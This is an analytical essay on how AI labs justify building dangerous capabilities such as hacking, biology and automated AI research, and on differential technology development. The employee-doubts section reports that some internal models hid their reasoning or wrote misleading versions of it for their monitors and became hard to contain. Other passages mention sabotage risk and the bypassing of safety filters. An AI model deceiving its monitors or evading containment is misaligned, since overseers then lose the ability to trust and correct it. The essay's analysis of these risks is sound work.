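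The nearest equivalent in medicine is the research on trial pass rates, but it measures how often drugs pass their trials, not whether the labs had evidence for their promises. Someone could apply Joshi's method to the health claims in the labs' policy submissions, investor filings and benefit reports. It would also be worth recording whether the source for each claim compares the result with what would have happened without AI. The zasocitinib trial would do well by that standard, at least in its comparison with the rival drug, but Hassabis's remark about the end of disease would fail.

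### Specialised systems and general models

Joshi's question about types of AI matters just as much for medicine, because a lab can't justify a dangerous general model by citing benefits that came from a safer, narrower system.

| Result | Type of system | Outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | General model, guided by a mathematician | A computer-checked proof | No proof since 1859 |
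| OpenAI's cloning study | General model | 79 times as many correct clones | A standard procedure |
| OpenAI's protein study | General model with an automated laboratory | 40% lower cost | The previous best |
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | Over 40% more new structures | Researchers who didn't use it |
| Rentosertib | Specialised | 98.4 ml more lung capacity | A 20.3 ml loss on placebo |
| Zasocitinib | Specialised, plus physics simulation | Clear skin in 36.5% of patients | 13.9% on a rival drug |

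Both results in patients came from specialised systems. Insilico calls its software generative AI, but it mainly generates molecules and can't write an exploit or run a company's computers. General models have so far produced proofs and better laboratory procedures. Developers who wanted only the medical benefits in this table could have achieved them without building a frontier model, which strengthens the case for favouring specialised systems.

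Amodei would object that he means a virtual biologist that chooses the problem, designs the experiments, directs the laboratory and invents new methods. He says explicitly that he isn't talking about AI as a tool for analysing data, and he treats AlphaFold only as a proof of principle. No specialised system does everything he describes. The two OpenAI studies are early evidence that a general model can do part of it. General models can also operate specialised tools, so the two types may increasingly work together.

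If he is right, the large medical benefits depend on the same general skill in biology that makes the models dangerous. A model that can improve a cloning procedure without help is also more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, which is why labs put safeguards on biological capabilities. To test how much the general model adds, labs could give one group of drug researchers specialised tools and another group the same tools plus a frontier model. They could then compare how many of each group's molecules succeed in phase 2.

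## How have labs decided about particular dangerous capabilities?

Labs have had to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities before anyone could measure most of the benefits. Hacking is the best-documented case, because one benefit, the repair of software flaws, can appear within weeks. In biology and automated AI research, labs have gone ahead with much less evidence that the benefits are worth the risks.

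### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that the skills that made Mythos Preview dangerous also made it "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws". It warned that similar models would soon reach people who wouldn't use them safely, and that cyberattacks could then become more frequent and destructive. It estimated that cybercrime might already cost $500 billion a year, but didn't estimate how much of that the project would prevent.

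As evidence, Anthropic described flaws the model had found. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic also offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that, by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer estimate also applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026.

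By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the company's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws and 97 were known to be patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By 2 November, as the likely head start ran out, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share known to be patched had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without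 a known patch had also grown, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

Critics think even this is generous. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure of benefit. VulnCheck also has some interest in the argument, because it sells data about software flaws.

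Both counts leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. These fixes may be the project's largest benefit, since those companies employ people to write and distribute patches. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are an example, but most partners haven't published comparable figures.

The quality of the reports matters too, because maintainers have to spend time on the bad ones. In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects, which could ask for unreviewed reports. The company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as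 low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Some evidence also bears on whether defenders needed a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their software. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to businesses fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Mythos Preview finds subtler flaws, so its total isn't directly comparable. But if too few people are available to fix flaws, a model that is better at finding them helps less than its list of discoveries suggests, and money for maintainers might have helped more.

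Anthropic widened access in steps. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. By early summer the company had also released Fable 5, with filters against misuse. Only weeks before that release, it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers of access, in which approved security professionals face fewer filters.

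The original decision holds up fairly well. Anthropic named the dangerous capability, gave it first to the people most able to repair widely used software, and published figures that let critics dispute the results. It delivered the head start it promised, but the figures don't show that the head start was long enough.

### Moonshot's filter

Moonshot faced a harder choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it wanted to publish the weights, after which it couldn't limit who used them. Moonshot hadn't set out to build a model that could hack, but Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found the model's ability to exploit security flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

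Moonshot said the benefit of open weights was that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. To address the risk, it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts at each. The filter lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin, so without the filter Moonshot would have published a stronger hacking model than DeepSeek's. With the filter, an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model would gain less from Moonshot's.

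The filter doesn't seem to have reduced the model's general skill much. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot published the weights in early November, and by 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index of general ability, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A score for the unfiltered version on the same coding test would show any loss more directly.

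Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because each time Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can later release a better one too. People who download the weights can also train the model further and may restore some of what the filter removed. Still, Moonshot published a comparison of the same model with and without a dangerous ingredient, which few developers have done, and other labs could copy the method whether or not they publish weights.

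### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and its security depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no ordinary software patch can repair them. The remedy is to replace the affected systems with post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers.

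Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tested their models' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems. They wanted to know what the models could do before releasing them, and to find weaknesses early enough to give defenders time to act. They pointed out that cryptographers have always built trust in a system by trying to break it. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, who argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

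The labs told the US government about their findings first, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

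The public evidence is thin. Neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor the government has named the affected standards or disclosed whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Without those details, people speculated online, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

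Two companies made similar discoveries separately, which is unusually good support for the argument that someone else would have made them. But both are among the world's most advanced labs, so this is little evidence of how long a criminal group or a less advanced lab would have needed. The announcement may also have shortened that time, because everyone now knows there is something to find.

Goldwasser's argument supports careful research by defenders more than it supports building stronger models. Keeping a model this capable from adversaries who lack one could delay them for years, but if the labs lose control of it, they will have supplied the means of attack. The decision to withhold the methods follows from the risk the companies named, but the public has to accept their assurance that the threat isn't immediate. Replacing the cryptography also can't protect data that an attacker copied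 before the change, if the weaknesses later make it readable.

### Have defenders gained more than attackers?

Labs often justify building hacking skills into their models by arguing that defenders will gain more from them than attackers. A proper test would compare the number of attacks AI prevented with the number it enabled. The available figures cover repairs and recorded break-ins, which are only rough substitutes for those counts.

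Defenders have clearly repaired more software flaws. Epoch AI found a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and is almost certain that this is partly because flaws have become easier to find. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and recorded attackers exploiting only two of them.

That could mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, or that most of the flaws were never much use to attackers and repairing them prevented little harm. The count of two doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes any attacks that nobody noticed.

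Meanwhile, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, though better reporting or a single large campaign could have inflated the count.

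The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, since restricting Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have obviously failed. But it suggests that finding obscure flaws in major software does little against the fastest-growing attacks. The agency believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

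Organisations differ greatly in how well they can do this. British and American agencies jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed reported that the agencies concluded it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had directed it and given it access. A small clinic benefits from Project Glasswing only when it installs the partners' updates, and it may gain nothing if its weakness is a reused password.

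The evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers. Large software makers have gained a lot, but small organisations may well be worse off. This is consistent with the long-run advantage for defenders that Carlini and colleagues predicted, but a lab that relies on their prediction should say how long the transition will last and who will be harmed in the meantime.

### Biology

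The leading labs chose to build biological capabilities and control who uses them. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI listed the benefits as faster drug discovery, better vaccines, enzymes for sustainable fuels and treatments for rare diseases. The risk was that the same capabilities could help people with little training recreate known biological threats, or help experts make weapons. OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework, and wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

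OpenAI planned to train its models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations automatically, ban offending accounts, and have experts try to defeat these defences. It also planned to work out how to give vetted institutions more helpful versions. In July 2025 it applied its safeguards for High-capability models to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. When it released GPT-5 that August, it announced a special access programme for life scientists.

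Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It did publish evidence of the risk, from a trial that scored people's plans in this area. Those who used Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Neither company published a similar trial of the benefit, such as whether vaccine researchers made faster progress with the model.

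Filters let a lab keep a dangerous capability in a model while blocking some of its uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In an automated test, these filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

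A low average refusal rate can still mean many refusals for the people with the best reason to use the model. If biologists sent one request in a hundred and received all the extra refusals, the filter would block 38% of their requests. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, but safety then depends on the vetting. Filters also protect only the conversations they run on, and Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off for millions of exchanges with contractors.

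The alternative is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those threats but left their performance on general tests about the same. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This approach matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals and filters.

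Anthropic tried the same approach in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It reported that filtering lowered a small model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tasks. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by 33%. The model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result doesn't show how much filtering would remove from a frontier model.

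Filtering training data may work better for removing dangerous knowledge of biology than for removing hacking skill. A model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary programming, while some dangerous biological knowledge appears in relatively few documents. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so the method is weaker for a model that can search the internet. A frontier model might also work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.

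How much useful skill a model loses depends on what the developer excludes from its training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a specialised model that reads and writes DNA sequences (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). As intended, the model then did poorly on the proteins of human viruses, but a scientist designing a vaccine needs to understand those same proteins. General tests of reading and reasoning wouldn't reveal such a loss, so a finding of "no loss of general ability" doesn't rule it out.

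OpenAI and Anthropic cite vaccine and drug work as benefits. Testing filtered and unfiltered models on that work would show how much filtering hurts their performance. If the loss were small, the labs could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate model for vetted scientists.

### Automating AI research

Labs deliberately pursue automated AI research, though they rank it among the most dangerous capabilities. The danger is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic assesses this capability as one of four threats in its Risk Reports. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes fully automated AI research as a Critical capability and says it will halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

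OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research intern. The 2028 goal is close to the capability at which OpenAI's own framework would require it to stop. OpenAI could meet the goal and still follow the framework if the required safeguards are ready first, but it has not published a deadline for them.

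The labs' main reason for automating AI research is that automated researchers could also do safety research. OpenAI made this argument in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which set out a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI broke up the team responsible within a year. Altman and Pachocki now list the automated researcher first among OpenAI's goals. Anthropic's models already do some of its safety research. The other reason is competition, since a lab that automates its research could soon be far ahead of the others.

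The safety argument works only if automation speeds up safety research more than it speeds up capability research. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerously capable systems are four years away and reliable ways to control them are six years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the dangerous systems arrive after two years and the controls after three, which is still too late. If AI triples the speed of safety research but makes capability research only one and a half times as fast, the controls arrive after two years, eight months before the dangerous systems.

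So far, researchers have mostly measured the dangerous side of automating AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

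Neither figure measures how much faster safety research has become. Safety research may well benefit less, because an automated researcher can use a test score to check quickly whether a model has become more capable, but nobody has an equally good score for whether it can be trusted. The labs could support their main argument by publishing separate estimates of the speedup in safety and capability research, along with each one's share of computing power.

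Anthropic keeps Model 2, the unreleased model in its August Risk Report, for internal use. This lowers the risk of misuse by customers, but it doesn't remove the risk that the model sabotages Anthropic's work or helps to speed up research dangerously, since both can happen inside the company.

Internal use also changes how a model benefits the public. People outside Anthropic can't use an internal model, so they benefit only from what the company does with it. For example, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Everyone can use such a proof once it is published. But if the company mainly uses an internal model to build the next one, the benefit depends on how good the next one turns out to be, and outsiders can't measure the benefit used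 to justify the internal model.

### What employees doubt

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

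The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show what share of employees agree. But their account fits what staff have said under their own names, including in July's open letter and in public warnings by Pachocki and Hubinger. Their account also weakens the safety argument for automated research. If a model can hide its reasoning from the people who check it, they have less reason to trust the safety research it produces.

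Some of the sources favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling narrower products based on them. An Anthropic spokesperson objected to this idea, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

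Both replies address the employees' fear that executives will put profit before safety. A delay for security is evidence of restraint, though postponing a model is much easier than deciding never to build it. Of the decisions described here, only Moonshot's removed even part of a dangerous skill from a frontier model during training.

| Decision | Benefit named | Risk named | Evidence offered | Choice | What happened next |
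|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Repaired flaws in critical software | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks | Thousands of flaws found, some decades old | Restrict to defenders | 629 known open-source patches by November; wider access in stages |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | More organisations able to check their own software | Open weights that push hacking ability further | 90.5% without the filter, 81% with it | Remove training material, then publish weights | Became the leading open-weight model on one index |
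| Anthropic and OpenAI, cryptography, December 2026 | Time for defenders to switch systems | Adversaries finding the same weaknesses | No technical details made public | Withhold the methods and restrict access | Both labs moved their own switch to early 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, biology, from May 2025 | Drugs, vaccines and other research | Help with biological weapons | Tests of risk and of filters, but no comparable trial of benefits | Build, filter, and give vetted users more access | OpenAI extended its safeguards to new models; Anthropic found a gap in its filters |
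| OpenAI, automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Faster science and safety research | Progress too fast to control | Success rates on research tasks | Build | Announced a research intern in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Model 2, August 2026 | Indirect, through the company's own work | Sabotage and runaway research | A risk assessment, with no separate measure of benefit | Keep internal | In November, Anthropic judged that it had met its threshold for automated research |

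## Can developers build the safer capabilities first?

Most of the labs' decisions about dangerous capabilities have been about who may use them once they exist. Differential technology development starts earlier, by influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Labs can do something like this fairly easily when they choose what to use a finished model for. Choosing which skills a model gains and when is harder, and labs have seldom tried.

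### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for the worst technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

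Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one body makes and enforces the decision. US export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Frontier AI is a mixed case because training a model takes enormous data centres that inspectors could find, but demand is very high and published weights are as easy to copy as encryption software.

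Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments, funders and companies. They call a technology risk-increasing if it does gradual harm to society or could cause a catastrophe. Sandbrink and colleagues then describe three kinds of technology that reduce such risks:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Coded locks on nuclear weapons are an example, and so is a filter that stops an AI model from answering questions about pathogens.
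- A defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying its source. A vaccine does this for a virus, and a software patch does it for a model that can hack.
- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A specialised drug-design system could be a substitute for a general model that also writes exploits.

Their main precedent is low-emission energy. Solar power was too expensive to compete at first, but persistent investment helped it improve. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Early support for a protective technology can therefore keep producing benefits. But solar power took decades to become competitive, and AI developers may have only a few years.

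### How order changes the total risk

Suppose a dangerous capability brings a 5% chance of catastrophe each year without a defence and a 0.5% chance with one. These numbers are invented. Before the capability exists, the risk is zero. Each technology arrives at the start of the year shown.

| Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years of danger without a defence | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
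|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 | 16.4% |
| Year 6 | Year 3 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Year 3 | Year 3 | 0 | 3.9% |
| Year 6 | Year 6 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 | 12.4% |
| Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 | 15.1% |

In the first row, the world faces three years at a 5% risk of catastrophe and five at 0.5%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all eight years is 0.95³ × 0.995⁵, or 83.6%, which leaves a 16.4% chance of catastrophe. Reversing the order removes the three 5% years and cuts the risk to 2.5%.

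Most of that improvement comes from closing the gap. If the defence arrives in year 3 and the danger isn't delayed, the risk is still only 3.9%. This matters for dual-use capabilities, because speeding up the defence avoids delaying their benefits by three years.

Delaying both technologies equally reduces the risk much less. If both arrive three years late, the gap between them stays the same and the risk falls only to 15.1%. Pausing the dangerous capability is far more useful if work on the defence continues, as in the fourth row. Bringing the defence forward by one year, from year 6 to year 5, cuts the risk by four percentage points even though the dangerous capability still arrives first.

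A defence only helps once people use it, but the example assumes that it works as soon as it arrives. Sandberg reports that the US military resisted the coded locks on its nuclear weapons for years, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. He also calls post-quantum cryptography a clear example of differential technology development, since researchers began building it long before quantum computers could break existing systems. When AI models found weaknesses in current cryptography in 2026, the replacement was available, but many organisations hadn't switched to it.

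Developers can't always build the defence first, because they sometimes need the dangerous technology to test it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, the best a lab can do is shorten the time between building the technology and having a defence, for example by giving safety researchers a new model well before customers get it.

### What developers would speed up or hold back

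#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a version called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). According to Big Think, he coined the term in response to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Buterin shares Andreessen's general enthusiasm for technology but worries that superintelligent AI, if built in the wrong way, could lead to doom or permanently disempower people.

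Vitalik Buterin would speed up the development of vaccines, secure software, tools for checking information and other defences that people can use without relying on a central authority. He would hold back systems that could put a few people, or an AI, permanently in charge. He has also suggested that if making developers legally liable for harm proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two at a critical moment.

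Decentralisation suits vaccines and secure software much better than it suits dual-use models. If nobody controls a model that finds software flaws, attackers can use it too. But a defence that one company controls could become a source of power over everyone else, which is a reason to be uneasy about Anthropic choosing who could use Mythos Preview.

Much of this work doesn't depend on frontier labs. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, has launched a programme for defensive acceleration.

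#### Differential AI development

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to AI itself. It recommends speeding up three groups of applications. Some would help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools. Others would help them cooperate, such as systems that negotiate agreements or verify that countries are keeping them. The rest would reduce particular risks by automating safety research, protecting model weights from theft or detecting new pathogens.

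Developers could build these tools sooner by collecting specialised training data, writing tests that reward the right skills, building better interfaces, or setting aside computing power. Forethought doesn't expect to bring any important application forward by decades. In some cases the gain might be only weeks, but when AI is improving quickly, even that could put a protective capability ahead of the danger it addresses. Forethought also warns that tools for cooperation could help a small group take power, or make threats more credible.

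This version focuses on speeding up protective tools because slowing down dangerous capabilities requires much more agreement. A single funder can pay for a protective tool, but delaying a dangerous capability requires every lab that could build it to hold back.

William MacAskill would restrict development further. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he considers the ability to automate AI research the most worrying capability because it could very quickly turn controllable systems into superintelligence. He suggests giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at this or other potentially catastrophic abilities, such as engineering pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would encourage tools for forecasting, policy advice and negotiation with grants, prizes or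 advance commitments to buy them.

MacAskill acknowledges that the rules might miss some dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. It would also be hard to distinguish permitted capabilities from prohibited ones, because AI research consists largely of programming. A company aiming only to sell a better coding assistant could make its model much better at automating AI research.

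#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would withhold agency, the pursuit of goals through action, from AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of confident guesses. Someone could ask how likely a drug is to work, but the system wouldn't set out to develop the drug.

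Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

The plan would speed up work on explanation and prediction and hold back autonomous planning. It deals better with models that pursue their own goals than with people who misuse them, since a correct answer about how a virus spreads is useful to both a vaccine designer and a weapon maker. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Scientist AI would therefore still need access restrictions. Bengio and his co-authors proposed it as a research plan and had no working system at frontier scale when they published the paper.

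#### Specialised systems

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposes that developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Suleyman's plan for Microsoft is similar. Both would speed up work on tools for diagnosis, drug design and engineering, and hold back general-purpose agents that act on their own.

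The best evidence that developers can build safer capabilities first comes from medicine, where the drugs with the strongest trial results came mostly from specialised software. Specialising a system in biology can keep it from being able to hack, but it doesn't remove the dangers within biology. Software built to design drugs, for example, has also generated candidate chemical weapons.

Specialised systems may also be a poor substitute for the virtual biologist that Amodei expects to bring the largest benefits. If he is right, relying on specialised systems would mean giving up or delaying a large benefit. Otherwise, labs could get most of the medical benefit from them with much less risk.

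### Can anyone really choose the order?

#### General models bring many skills at once

A single training run produces many skills, but the theory assumes that developers can speed up or slow down technologies separately. Sandberg accepts that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and hard to predict.

*Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team at Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing software flaws, while deliberately avoiding improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. This restraint may have delayed the dangerous skill a little, but about half a year later it emerged in Mythos Preview through general improvement in the models' programming ability.

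The reply is that developers can at least partly separate some safer skills from dangerous ones, as they have done by filtering training data. When a lab can't separate them, it can still decide who gets them first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders then get a head start of months, which protects less than never giving attackers the skills but may be enough to fix the most important software.

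#### It is hard to tell which side a technology helps

Nielsen lists several technologies that look defensive but might not be. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. An attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. According to Sandberg, Soviet military censors in the 1960s saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar. American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber.

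Superintelligence is the most awkward case. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies people should want early, because it could help reduce other risks, including those of nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that it would make those risks worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. A lab could use Bostrom's argument to describe its entire frontier programme as differential technology development, and the principle would then give the lab no reason to build anything differently.

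Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes fairly easy, especially when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature or when progress comes in small steps. Making a virus more transmissible is obviously riskier than making vaccines faster, but the risk of finding software flaws is much harder to judge. AI developers can test a model instead of relying entirely on a forecast. Anthropic's Firefox experiment, for example, measured how much better its newer model was at writing exploits. A lab could run similar tests throughout training and change course if the model got better at exploiting flaws much faster than at repairing them. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators with different points of view.

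Even a real defence may protect the wrong things. *beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that defensive technologies preserve the status quo, which isn't always good. Another post, *Thinking Out Loud*, notes that large cars shift danger onto people in smaller ones. AI security tools could do the same if they protect large companies and attackers turn to small clinics.

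#### Markets may swamp small efforts

Companies spend so much on AI that a grant for a protective tool might make no difference. Someone might have built the tool anyway, or the next general model might do the same job for almost nothing. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that these effects can make it very difficult to achieve a large, lasting speed-up in a tool's development. It recommends choosing tools with few paying customers, and work that will take longer to automate, such as experiments limited by how fast living things grow.

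Nielsen points out that markets supply safety well when the buyer suffers from a lack of it. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, is hard to measure or falls on strangers. A company will pay for a coding assistant because it saves money, but has much less reason to pay for a system that detects a pandemic in another country. A small grant is therefore likely to achieve more in pandemic detection than in coding.

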